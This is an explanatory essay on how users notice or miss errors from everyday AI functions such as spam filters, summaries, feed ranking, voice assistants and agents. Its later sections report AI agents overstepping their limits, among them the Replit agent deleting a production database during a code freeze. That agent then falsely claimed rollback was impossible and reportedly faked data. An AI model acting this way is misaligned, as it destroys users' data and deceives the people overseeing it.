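# Observable and unobservable AI errors in everyday products, and how people notice and understand them

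## What an AI error is and when a user can observe it

Many everyday products use artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from data how to predict, sort or write. A phone keyboard corrects spelling, a social network ranks the posts in a feed, and an AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal for its user, such as finding and booking a hotel. All of these functions sometimes go wrong. Users can see some of the errors as they happen, but other errors leave no sign that a user would find until much later, if ever. A user who does not know about an error cannot correct it, complain about it or learn to expect the next one.

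When someone uses a Gmail account on an iPhone, at least three AI functions handle the same mail, and each fails in a different way. Google has long used AI to block spam in Gmail, and it has since added AI summaries of email conversations and a proofreading tool, as ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features* describes. By June 2026 the summaries had reached free accounts worldwide, according to Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026). The phone adds autocorrect.

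Autocorrect mistakes are the best-known example of observable AI errors. Until Apple changed the feature with iOS 17, the iPhone keyboard replaced a common expletive with "ducking" (Fortune, 2023), and users could see the replacement if they looked at the screen.

Andrew Bonar describes the summary error in emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes*. Gmail displayed an itinerary card above a flight confirmation, with a departure time of 1:15 PM in red and 3:20 PM struck through beside it. Travel companies usually show a changed departure time this way, but this flight's time had not changed. The struck-through times belonged to the return leg, which was in the same email.

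Spam filters make the least noticeable error of the three when they put a wanted message in the spam folder. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) mention in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that two of them were embarrassed to find such messages in their spam folders, long unanswered.

### Wrong by which standard

Calling any of these an error means judging the output against a standard, and at least three are possible: the facts, the designer's specification, and the user's purpose. The flight card was factually wrong. "Ducking" is harder to classify because autocorrect makes no factual claim and, as far as an outsider can tell, the keyboard was doing what Apple had set it to do. It was an error only by the standard of the user's purpose, because the person typing meant the other word.

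*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which concerns software that detects errors in conversations between people and robots, uses two definitions of an error. The first is a noticeable departure from the behaviour that the robot's designers intended. The second is a moment when the user interrupts to correct a mismatch between what the robot did and what they expected. The definitions overlap, but a robot can depart from its design without bothering anyone, or follow its design exactly and still be corrected. The second definition also misses mistakes that users notice but let pass, and the paper acknowledges that neither definition captures every error.

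Some researchers put the user's standard first. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), a review of research on robots' failures, takes the view that a system merely performs a function, and whether the outcome counts as a success depends on the standpoint of some human stakeholder. Glassman and colleagues reach a similar position for writing and summarising, where there is often no single best output to compare with, and only the writer knows what the next sentence was supposed to do.

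If errors were defined only by users' expectations, however, every disappointed wish would count as one. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for product teams from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, describes two listeners who use a music service. One assumes that the service draws only on the songs she has marked as favourites, so she takes a recommendation from another genre for a mistake, while the other assumes that it uses many signals and sees nothing wrong. Expectations also change over time. A new user may not mind irrelevant recommendations but would regard them as errors after a year of marking favourites.

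An AI error is an output or action of an AI function that is false, or that fails the purpose the user reasonably had for it. A purpose is reasonable if a person could fairly expect the product to serve it, given what the product offers. The listener who misread how the service works therefore has a weak claim that an error occurred, and someone who jokingly asks a smart speaker to take out the trash has none. The designer's specification matters only through the expectations it gives people, so "ducking" is an error whatever Apple intended. Some cases remain borderline, and probably would under any definition.

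### The categories in Google's Guidebook

The same chapter of Google's People + AI Guidebook sorts errors partly by cause and partly by who notices them. In a *context error*, the system works as intended, but the user perceives an error because the action was poorly explained, clashed with the user's idea of the system, or rested on a bad assumption. The Guidebook's example is a friend's flight confirmation that creates an event on your calendar when you don't want or need it. In a *failstate*, the system's limits prevent it from giving the right answer, or any answer, as when an app that recognises many animals finds no match for one that was missing from its training data.

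The Guidebook uses the term *background error* for an error that neither the user nor the system registers. The term can be confusing because it applies to errors in both foreground and background functions. A foreground function is an AI function whose output the user asks for or sees as it is produced. Search is a foreground function, yet the Guidebook's own example of a background error is a search engine that returns a wrong result the user cannot recognise as wrong. A background function, such as a spam filter, runs without a request each time, and the user sees only its effects.

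*Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) adopts the Guidebook's categories but describes context errors as invisible to the end user, whereas the Guidebook lists them among the errors users perceive. Both descriptions can fit the same event. The friend's flight sits unseen in the calendar until the owner opens that week, and then it is obvious. If the category depends on whether someone has noticed the error, it changes once the owner sees the flight. It seems better to ask separately whether the user could have noticed an error and whether the user did.

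### Observable, unobservable and unnoticed errors

An *observable error* is one that a user could detect at the time from what is available to them in ordinary use. An *unobservable error* is one they could not detect this way, though it may become observable later. An *unnoticed error* is any error the user has not registered, whether or not it was observable.

Other writers classify errors differently. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for instance, labels a failure in a chatbot conversation "visible" if the user noticed and reacted to it, and "invisible" if the user did not notice or react to it. Because these labels depend on what the user did, the "invisible" failures are closest to unnoticed errors, and many of them may have been observable.

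The error in Bonar's flight card was observable, because the airline's email was directly beneath it and the card itself gave the flight's duration as 25 minutes. A search by Elena Glassman is a less clear-cut case. She asked Google how the probability of fraternal twins changes with the mother's age, and an AI-generated answer listed rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35. A second box on the results page gave the same numbers from the same website, which at a glance looked like independent confirmation. When she opened the source, she found that the figures covered only pregnancies from assisted reproductive technology, where doctors often transfer several embryos at once. The source also gave an even higher rate for women under 35, which both answers left out. The numbers were copied accurately but did not answer her question, and she could not have learned this from the results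 page without opening the source.

One click is probably within reach in ordinary use, since the link was there. "Ordinary use" is much harder to apply to summaries of long documents. Glassman and colleagues point out that to be sure a summary has left out nothing important, a reader has to read the whole original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A summary of an email thread can drop a qualification or turn a disagreement into a consensus. Tom's Guide's *I don’t use AI to write my emails* describes going back to the original messages for anything consequential and otherwise relying on the summary to see where to start reading. That is sensible, and it suggests that "ordinary use" depends on the stakes and includes opening the thread to confirm a deadline, but not to verify small talk.

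An error can also be observable to one person and not to another looking at the same screen. Suppose a clinic in Berlin writes that an appointment is at *halb drei*, German for 2:30, and the mail app translates this as "half past three". A patient who reads German can catch the mistake if the app shows the original next to the translation, but not if it only reads the English version aloud. A patient who doesn't know German sees a grammatical English sentence with a plausible time, so he can't observe the error until he arrives an hour late.

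Of the factors that affect whether a user can observe an error, researchers mention knowledge most. *AI Mismatches* (2025) counts errors as easy to detect when they are visible and recognising them takes no specialised knowledge, like a spelling mistake in a word processor. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) contrasts medical diagnosis, where finding an error takes training, with a self-driving car's explanations of its driving, where lay people can often spot one. But it also cites an earlier finding that non-experts tended to believe a system's explanations even when they were wrong, so people may not use the knowledge they have.

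*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) cites studies in which users missed more than half of speech-recognition errors when they had no visual cues. Presumably, some of those errors were impossible to hear, while someone listening closely could have heard others. For example, if a phone transcribes a dictated "their" as "there" and reads the text back, the user can't hear the error because the two words sound identical.

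Product makers decide much of what a user can observe and control. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly documented incidents with AI agents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved. When the same model fails at the same task, users may therefore be able to observe the failure in one product but not in another. Incident records are an uneven source because they mainly cover cases that reached the press, but this conclusion hardly depends on the number of incidents.

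On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checking suffered high failure rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail put a banner on the affected messages warning that it had not scanned them, according to Google's incident report (Google, 2026). The banner made a failure in a function that people normally never see observable to anyone who opened their mail. Gmail showed it because the filter had not fully classified the messages. A warning about missing checks would not apply when the filter runs normally but misclassifies a message.

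### Detection, perception and understanding

A user deals with an observable error in three stages. *Detection* is registering that something is not as expected. *Perception* is judging that this is an error, whose error it is, and how serious it is. *Understanding* is knowing why the error happened and when it is likely to recur. The first two correspond roughly to what Glassman and colleagues call noticing and judging.

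Bonar's account shows how far apart detection, perception and understanding can be. He detected the red departure time immediately but thought the airline had changed the flight, so he looked into whether it owed him compensation and checked the weather for a possible cause. He perceived the error when he recognised that the flight was unchanged and the card was wrong, and understood it when he worked out that the card had mixed the two legs of the trip. He now treats the airline's own app or booking page as the reliable source.

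Some users stop after the first stage, seeing an error without suspecting the product. BGR's *iPhone Users Are Frustrated With One iOS 26 Feature* describes a keyboard fault that people may have blamed on their own typing. A YouTuber filmed himself in slow motion hitting the right letters while the phone, with autocorrect off, entered the wrong ones. This example is limited because the fault was in the keyboard software rather than autocorrect, and one recording can't show how common it was.

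People discover other errors only through someone else. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* recounts the psychologist Abigail Sellen's complaint that much had been written about human error but little about how people detect it. The review also lists errors that the person concerned misses and someone else detects. With email, this can happen when a sender phones to ask why nobody has replied.

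### The chance of catching an error

The path from an error to a user who recognises it as one can be written as a product of three chances:

chance of catching an error = chance that a cue is available × chance that the user notices it × chance that the user judges it an error

A cue is anything that would reveal the error, such as the 25-minute duration on the flight card. Each chance after the first applies only to errors that got through the step before. With invented numbers, suppose that 60% of a product's errors leave a cue, that the user notices half of those cues, and that the user rightly judges 70% of what they notice to be an error. Then

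0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

and the user catches about one error in five. Out of 100 errors, 40 were unobservable and 30 were observable but missed, which makes 70 unnoticed errors. In another 9 cases the user noticed something and explained it away, as the typist did. That leaves 21.

None of the three rates looks alarming alone, but their product is still poor. If this user noticed every available cue, the figure would rise to 0.42, and with perfect judgement as well it would reach 0.6, the share of errors that have a cue. Going higher would take new cues, which only a change in the product or its surroundings can supply. If every error had a cue, and attention and judgement stayed the same, the figure would be 0.35. In practice, changing one factor may change the others, since a screen full of warnings could easily lower the share that anyone reads. It also makes no sense to multiply a rate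 from a study of chatbots by one from a study of spam filters, because each rate holds only for the errors and people in its own study.

The formula leaves out understanding because a person can catch an error without knowing why it happened. Complaints cover only the errors that pass all three steps and that users bother to report. A product that receives few complaints may therefore make few errors, or many that leave no cue. Google PAIR tells product teams that user feedback is unlikely to uncover errors nobody has noticed, and that finding them takes a dedicated quality-assurance process.

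## How foreground and background functions show or hide errors

When someone asks a smart speaker for a song, a model turns the speech into text, other software picks a track, and the speaker plays it. The user hears the song but usually doesn't see the text, so they may not be able to tell whether a wrong song came from a misheard title, a bad search or a mislabelled track. Whether an error leaves a visible sign depends largely on how many of these steps the product shows.

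For an error to be observable, four conditions should hold:

- The product displays the output or its effect.
- The user has something to compare it with, such as the word they meant to type.
- The effect comes soon enough for the user to link it to its cause.
- The user knows that the function exists.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Someone who has never heard of autocorrect can still see a wrong word on the screen, though they would probably assume it was their own typo. But even an attentive expert can't tell that an output is wrong without something to compare it with.

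### Six everyday functions

| Function | What the product displays | What the user can compare it with | When the effect appears | Whether the user knows of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect | The replacement word | The word they meant | At once | Usually |
| Speech recognition | A transcript, or only the resulting action | What they said | Usually at once | Yes, but not always that it is listening |
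| Navigation | The chosen route | Their own knowledge of the roads | During the drive, or never | Yes |
| Feed ranking | The chosen posts | Very little | Over weeks, if at all | Not always |
| Automatic photo enhancement | The processed picture | The scene, while they are still there | At once | Often not |
| Card-fraud detection | A declined payment, or nothing | Their own purchases | At once, or on the next statement | Usually, in outline |

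Autocorrect meets all four conditions, which is probably why its mistakes are so well known. Dictation comes close when the transcript is on the screen, because the speaker knows what they said. But a smart speaker can mistake ordinary talk for a command. In one incident from Wang and colleagues' collection, an Amazon Alexa device in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple had not asked for anything, so they had no reason to look for a result, and they found out when the employee told them.

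A navigation error is obvious if the route ends at a closed road, but much harder to notice if the route is ten minutes slower than another, because the driver takes only one of them. The app may list alternatives with estimated times, but those estimates come from the same traffic data and may be wrong in the same way. Unlike a tourist, a commuter who knows the area can compare the route with their own experience of driving there.

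Feed ranking shows the items it selected and leaves out the rest. Glassman and colleagues point out that users of recommender systems either never see the other options or would have to scroll impractically far to reach them. Users also can't see how their own ratings changed the selection. If a feed buries a close friend's post about moving abroad, the feed still looks normal. The user may hear about the move months later and is unlikely to blame the ranking.

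Photographers can compare an enhanced photo with the original scene only briefly, because most phone cameras save only the processed picture by default. If the software sharpens a blurred 3 on a parking sign into an 8, the photographer can catch the mistake while standing in front of the sign, but not later at home. Faces are easier to check. Wang and colleagues mention an Asian student at MIT who asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, and she could compare the picture with her own face.

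When card-fraud software blocks a genuine purchase, the customer finds out at the till, but the terminal may not show a reason, so the customer may suspect a problem with the card or the balance. If the software misses a fraudulent payment, the customer sees nothing until an unfamiliar purchase appears on a statement. Some banks send a notification for every payment, which lets customers check each one immediately, even if the fraud model stays the same.

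### When designers put a function in the background

Product makers can often choose whether a function runs in the foreground or the background. *Design AI user experiences*, a web.dev course module from Google for developers, gives the example of a blog editor that suggests headlines. The editor can wait until the writer clicks a button, or it can prepare headlines while the writer works and show them when the cursor enters the title field. The headlines could be identical in both versions.

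The module classes spam filters and entertainment recommendations as background AI and notes that users can benefit from such functions without knowing that AI is involved. However, a user who doesn't know about a function can't suspect it when something goes missing. The module also recommends background AI for low-risk tasks where user control wouldn't improve the outcome much. Spam filtering fits this description badly because a filter can misplace a job offer, and often only the recipient could have known that the message mattered.

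### The spam filter's four outcomes

A message is either spam or genuine, and the filter either delivers it or removes it.

| Message | Where the filter puts it | What the user sees in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spam folder | Nothing |
| Spam | Inbox | An unwanted message |
| Genuine | Inbox | A wanted message |
| Genuine | Spam folder | Nothing |

Users can't tell from their inbox whether a spam filter has correctly removed an advert or wrongly removed a job offer, because neither message appears there. The only filtering error they see is spam that gets through.

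*Spam filter analysis* (2004) measures the two kinds of error separately:

false acceptance rate = spam let through ÷ all spam

false rejection rate = genuine messages filtered out ÷ all genuine messages

The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate don't mean much without each other, because a filter could bring the first to zero by blocking every message, or the second to zero by blocking none.

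Developers generally prefer letting some spam through to losing genuine mail. According to Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), most filters are set to lose very little genuine mail, because users worry much more about losing wanted messages than about receiving spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) cites the programmer Paul Graham's argument that losing even a small amount of genuine mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because people then have to check the spam folder. A cautious setting also puts more of the filter's errors in the inbox, where people can see them.

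Whether a filtered message counts as an unobservable error depends on the person's habits. Someone who reads through the spam folder every day can observe it. Glassman and Kummerfeld, however, forward mail from one account to another, and the forwarding account holds back whatever it labels as spam. Their spam is therefore split between two accounts, so checking the spam folder of the one they normally read is not enough.

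### Why user reports mislead developers

Developers learn about errors partly from the buttons that let users report spam or mark a message as not spam. Users can report only the errors they find, which distorts the error counts.

Suppose a spam filter receives 1,000 messages, 600 of them spam and 400 genuine. It lets 30 spam messages through and sends 20 genuine ones to the spam folder, so both error rates are 5%. Suppose also that users report half of the spam in their inboxes but only a tenth of the genuine mail in their spam folders, because few of them look there. The developer then receives 15 reports of missed spam and 2 of lost mail. Based on the reports, missed spam appears 7.5 times as common as lost mail, but it is actually 1.5 times as common.

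If the developer responds by making the filter stricter, it can get worse while appearing to improve. Suppose the new version lets only 10 spam messages through but removes 50 genuine ones. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 60, and the false rejection rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. With the same reporting habits, the developer now gets 5 reports of each kind, so the total falls from 17 to 10. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever a change replaces errors that people report with errors that they don't.

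Google's engineers knew early on that users often left spam filter errors unreported. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that Gmail learned from its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons, but many users hardly ever looked in the spam folder to report mistakes. An unreported message in the inbox wasn't necessarily good mail either. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new form of spam, the system could train on most of the copies as examples of good mail.

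The paper's abstract nevertheless treats how rarely users feel the need to check their spam as evidence of the filter's precision. The filter may well have been precise, but people who trusted it and never looked would have behaved the same way if it had been losing a legitimate message every week.

Errors that nobody reported may also have counted against a sender's later mail. Gmail kept a reputation score for each sender, which combined users' reports with the filter's own classifications. It immediately labelled mail from senders with very low scores as spam. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) calls the underlying problem "one-sided feedback". If users never check the mail that a filter marks as spam, the filter gets feedback only on the mail it delivered. Similarly, search engines get no feedback on documents they didn't retrieve, and advertising systems get none on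 adverts they didn't display.

Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 website visitors, in which 52% said they regularly checked their spam for genuine messages and 12% said they never did. The poll is old, and visitors to a computer security site are presumably more careful than most people, so the share of ordinary users who check today could be much lower.

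Developers can get a fairer sample by asking users about messages chosen at random. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes how Microsoft did this with its Hotmail service. Every day, the company asked more than 200,000 volunteers to label messages picked at random from their incoming mail as good or spam, whether the filter was going to deliver them to the inbox, send them to the junk folder or delete them. Volunteers therefore saw filtered messages they would never have looked for. The poll still missed a significant share of mail that Hotmail deleted immediately, for example because it came from a known spammer, so a mistake in a block list could have stayed hidden. Adobe's *Microsoft (Hotmail, Outlook, Windows Live, etc.)*, an undated guide for companies that send bulk email, also describes Microsoft polling a group of trusted users.

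The volunteers often disagreed about which messages were spam. Chang and colleagues grouped near-identical messages and estimated that at least 8.1% to 21.2% of all mail belonged to mailings that some recipients labelled as spam and others as good. The higher figure assumes that nobody labelled a message by mistake. One customer may want a shop's monthly newsletter while another considers it spam, so even with a perfect sample, a developer couldn't determine a single correct label for it.

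Reporting an error doesn't always make much difference. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) examined how email services handled political mail during the 2020 US election, including what changed after a user moved all of it from spam to the inbox. Gmail began delivering a higher share of the mail after the first time a user did this. Outlook had initially marked the most mail as spam, but its spam percentages fell by only 5% for emails from the left and 8.3% for those from the right. An Outlook user could easily have concluded that moving messages to the inbox was pointless.

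### Errors in output that the user can see

Foreground functions do better on most of the four conditions, because the user asked for the output and has it on the screen. But the user often lacks anything good to compare it with. Glassman and colleagues illustrate this with AI summaries of court documents, which legal technology companies were piloting for judges in place of summaries by paralegals. They distinguish three ways a summary can go wrong.

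An *omission* leaves out something the reader needed, such as a circumstance the judge would have considered crucial to understanding the offence. A *hallucination* adds something that isn't in the source. Because language models produce statistically likely text, the addition tends to be plausible and doesn't arouse suspicion. A *misrepresentation* changes the meaning by rewording the source or dropping context. In legal English, a tiny change in wording can be enough. For example, an American lawyer may read "agree to assign" very differently from "hereby assign".

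Hallucinations and misrepresentations appear in the text, so a reader with the right knowledge might catch them, but when something is omitted, even that reader has nothing to examine. Wang and colleagues' collection includes an A$440,000 Deloitte report for an Australian government department. The report contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm identified the errors after publication.

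An omission can mislead a searcher. When Glassman looked up twin rates, the answers left out the rate for women under 35. Glassman and colleagues argue that a searcher fills such a gap with her own expectations, perhaps without realising it. Most people don't meet many twins, so she would probably assume a low rate for younger women, and the list would then seem to confirm that the rate rises with age. Glassman had vaguely remembered this pattern before she searched. The rate does rise with age in natural conception, but the figures she found were for assisted reproduction and didn't show a rise.

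Another of her searches, on the daily dose of folate in pregnancy, went better because the results disagreed. Google displayed extracts from two sources whose doses differed tenfold, so she opened both. One extract described a recommendation from 1992, and the other applied only to pregnancies at higher risk of neural tube defects. Contradictory outputs alert the user to a possible error even if she can't tell which is wrong, while matching outputs can falsely reassure her, as in the twins search.

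Users may also not notice that a system has made a choice. A writing assistant that suggests three ways to continue a sentence has left out a huge number of others. Glassman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people focused on certain suggestions without realising there were other options.

A second AI system might catch some of the mistakes in a summary, but readers would then have to consider its mistakes too. An interface that fades the less important words of the original, instead of deleting them, at least lets readers see the full text. A developer who relies on complaints about summaries will underestimate omissions, much as spam reports underestimate how much legitimate mail is lost to the filter.

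### How AI agents move work out of view

A user can read an AI-generated summary before acting on it, but an AI agent may change files, send messages or spend money before the user sees any result. Wang and colleagues mention a user who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

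To study such failures, Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its interaction with the people using or encountering it. They count chatbots and voice assistants as agents, so the collection covers much more than software that acts on an account.

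They then developed 12 failure modes from the incidents and grouped them into three stages. An incident can count under several modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
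| | Limited visibility: they can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: it does more than the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: the error is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
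| | Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority: permission for one purpose carries over to others | 16 | 28 |
| | Dependency: people come to rely on it for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 49 | 5 |

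Wang and colleagues coded autonomy by the role people actually had when the failure happened. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the agent made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed what had happened. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed closely on autonomy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect).

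All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because they derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. They also warn against reading the counts as frequencies in real use. Still, "no timely intervention" was concentrated at high autonomy, as one would expect when an agent reports back after it has finished. Even if the report is accurate and the error is easy to see, the user can no longer prevent it.

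Their main conclusion is that what users can see, stop and undo depends on the deployment configuration as well as the model. The configuration includes how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved, whether one of those points comes before the step that matters, and whether the user can reverse that step. Wang and colleagues give the example of a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, he would have received a list and could have judged any mistakes in it before spending money.

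This compares a real incident with an imagined one. Each incident in the collection involves a single configuration, so the collection can't show how often the same model would have failed in another. Wang and colleagues propose evaluations that vary the configuration while keeping the model and the task fixed. Part of their conclusion is hard to dispute even without those tests, because people can't stop a purchase they only learn about afterwards.

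### The Replit database deletion

Replit is an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was using the agent when it deleted his production database, which held live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. He found out about the deletion after it was complete.

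If the agent had followed the instruction, Lemkin could have seen the error in time to prevent it. But the instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing else in the product stopped the agent from running the command. Wang and colleagues therefore use the case as an example of insufficient control.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work, while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback feature covers database changes. The product therefore had a way to undo the deletion, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried it.

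The agent also produced an explanation that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. Lemkin had little reason to rely on this explanation, because it came from the system that had just been wrong about the rollback and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had also faked data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. Tom's Hardware adds that code freezes were supposed to hold from then on. These are mostly configuration changes. With separate databases, the same model could misread the same instruction and destroy only test data. Masad's announcement doesn't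 prove that the safeguards worked, but it fits Wang and colleagues' view that a better model is not the only remedy.

### What incident records leave out

Records of even this widely reported case are unreliable in places. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The entry would mislead a researcher studying whether users can repair an agent's mistakes. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July 2025, the day Lemkin posted about the deletion on X.

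The two repositories that Wang and colleagues used also lack much of the information needed to answer their question. Neither records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. The researchers had to infer autonomy from news reports, which had only enough detail to distinguish two levels. Cases where the user approves a plan in advance and cases where the user sees only a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, though only in the first could the user have stopped the error.

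Coverage is also incomplete. A comparison of 36 entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from one repository and 16 from the other, found only six incidents that appeared in both. Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search would have missed about 230 relevant records among the 2,775 it left out. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

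The repositories can include only failures that somebody noticed, linked to an AI product and made public. Limited visibility has the fewest incidents of the 12 modes, at 38. Such failures may be rare, or people may not notice them because they can't see what the agent is doing.

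## How an unnoticed error becomes harmful later

A job offer in the spam folder costs the applicant nothing on the first day, when there is still plenty of time to answer. The harm comes later, and an unnoticed error can lead to it by four routes:

- *Repetition.* Each error is too small to matter, but the same error happens many times and the effects add up.
- *Propagation.* Another system or person acts on the wrong output.
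- *Expiry.* The chance to correct the error passes before anyone finds it.
- *Missing feedback.* Nobody reports the error, so the developer doesn't fix it and it keeps happening.

The same error can cause harm in several of these ways at once. If the filter keeps misfiling mail from one employer and no applicant reports it, each lost offer expires on its own deadline.

### Active failures and latent conditions

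*Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes two sources of accidents in hospitals and other hazardous workplaces. *Active failures* are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually brief. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. They can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger.

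Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole doesn't normally cause an accident, because another slice stops the hazard. Harm usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason was writing about human error, so his terms apply only loosely to a spam filter. If a single wrong output counts as an active failure, the misfiled job offer is one. The latent conditions are the rule that empties the spam folder after a month and the decision not to notify the recipient about each filtered message. Neither decision was foolish. A filter that notified the recipient about every piece of spam would be useless, and Reason says explicitly that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken.

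The distinction matters in practice because people can examine the deletion rule before it does damage, even though they can't predict which message the filter will misfile next. The comparison with hospitals is weaker here because a nurse knows that checking the dose is part of the job, while many phone owners don't know that the product depends on them to check the spam folder.

### Repetition in Facebook's feed

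Facebook's software moves some posts down the feed, including those from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. From October 2021 this process sometimes failed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report in which engineers called the problem a "massive ranking failure". Views of posts from the repeatedly flagged accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The software also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers saw the surge but couldn't find its cause. It subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

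Users had almost no chance of noticing. Suppose, as an illustration, that someone normally saw ten such posts a week. A 30% rise would make it thirteen, and three more dubious posts among hundreds don't look like a malfunction. Over ten weeks, that would add 30 posts for this person and 30 million for a million people like them. In any such case, only the company can see the total, because it can add up views across accounts.

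It is unclear how much harm this did. The internal report estimated that the failure exposed up to half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks", but not all of those views necessarily contained a harmful post. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, confirmed the incident but said that internal metrics had increased slightly and temporarily on five occasions, with no meaningful long-term effect on them. Neither account identifies a user who believed something false because of the fault.

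The fault closely fits Reason's description of a latent condition. According to the internal documents, it entered the software in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. Carpenter (2022) recounts in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that the public learned of the failure from an article in The Verge, which appeared almost three weeks after the repair.

### Propagation in the Amazon Echo case

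In May 2018, a Portland woman named Danielle told the television station KIRO 7 that an Alexa device, an Amazon Echo smart speaker, had sent a private conversation between her and her husband to one of his employees. Amazon attributed the event to four misrecognitions in a row, in a statement that also appears in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her* (Pullen, 2018). Amazon (2018) repeated this explanation in a letter to two US senators and described the signals that an Echo gives while it is listening. The table combines the explanation with these signals.

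| What the people said | What the software took it for | What the device did | What the family could have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that sounded like "Alexa" | The wake word | Began streaming audio to Amazon | A blue light on the device, and a tone if they had switched that setting on |
| More conversation | A request to send a message | Asked "To whom?" | The spoken question |
| More conversation | A name in their contact list | Asked them to confirm the name | A second spoken question |
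| More conversation | "Right" | Sent the recording | Voice recordings in the Alexa app, if they had looked there |

Each misrecognition made the next one possible. After falsely detecting its wake word, the device mistook the conversation for a command, which led it to wait for a name. The last error caused it to send the result to someone outside the house.

Amazon had several safeguards against this. Its servers reanalyse the audio to verify the wake word, and they are supposed to stop processing speech that isn't meant for Alexa. Alexa also asks the customer to confirm before an important action such as sending a message. In Reason's terms these are separate slices of cheese, but they were not fully independent, because they all relied on software interpreting the same background talk. A confirmation button on a phone would have been a more independent check because it doesn't rely on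 interpreting speech.

Amazon said that Alexa had asked both questions aloud, but Danielle said that the device had given no audible warning before it sent the recording. The device may have spoken without anyone hearing it over the conversation, but the published accounts don't settle the matter. If the questions were loud enough to hear, the error was observable and the family missed it. Otherwise, the family had only the blue light, which shows that a device is streaming audio but not that it is about to send a message to a colleague.

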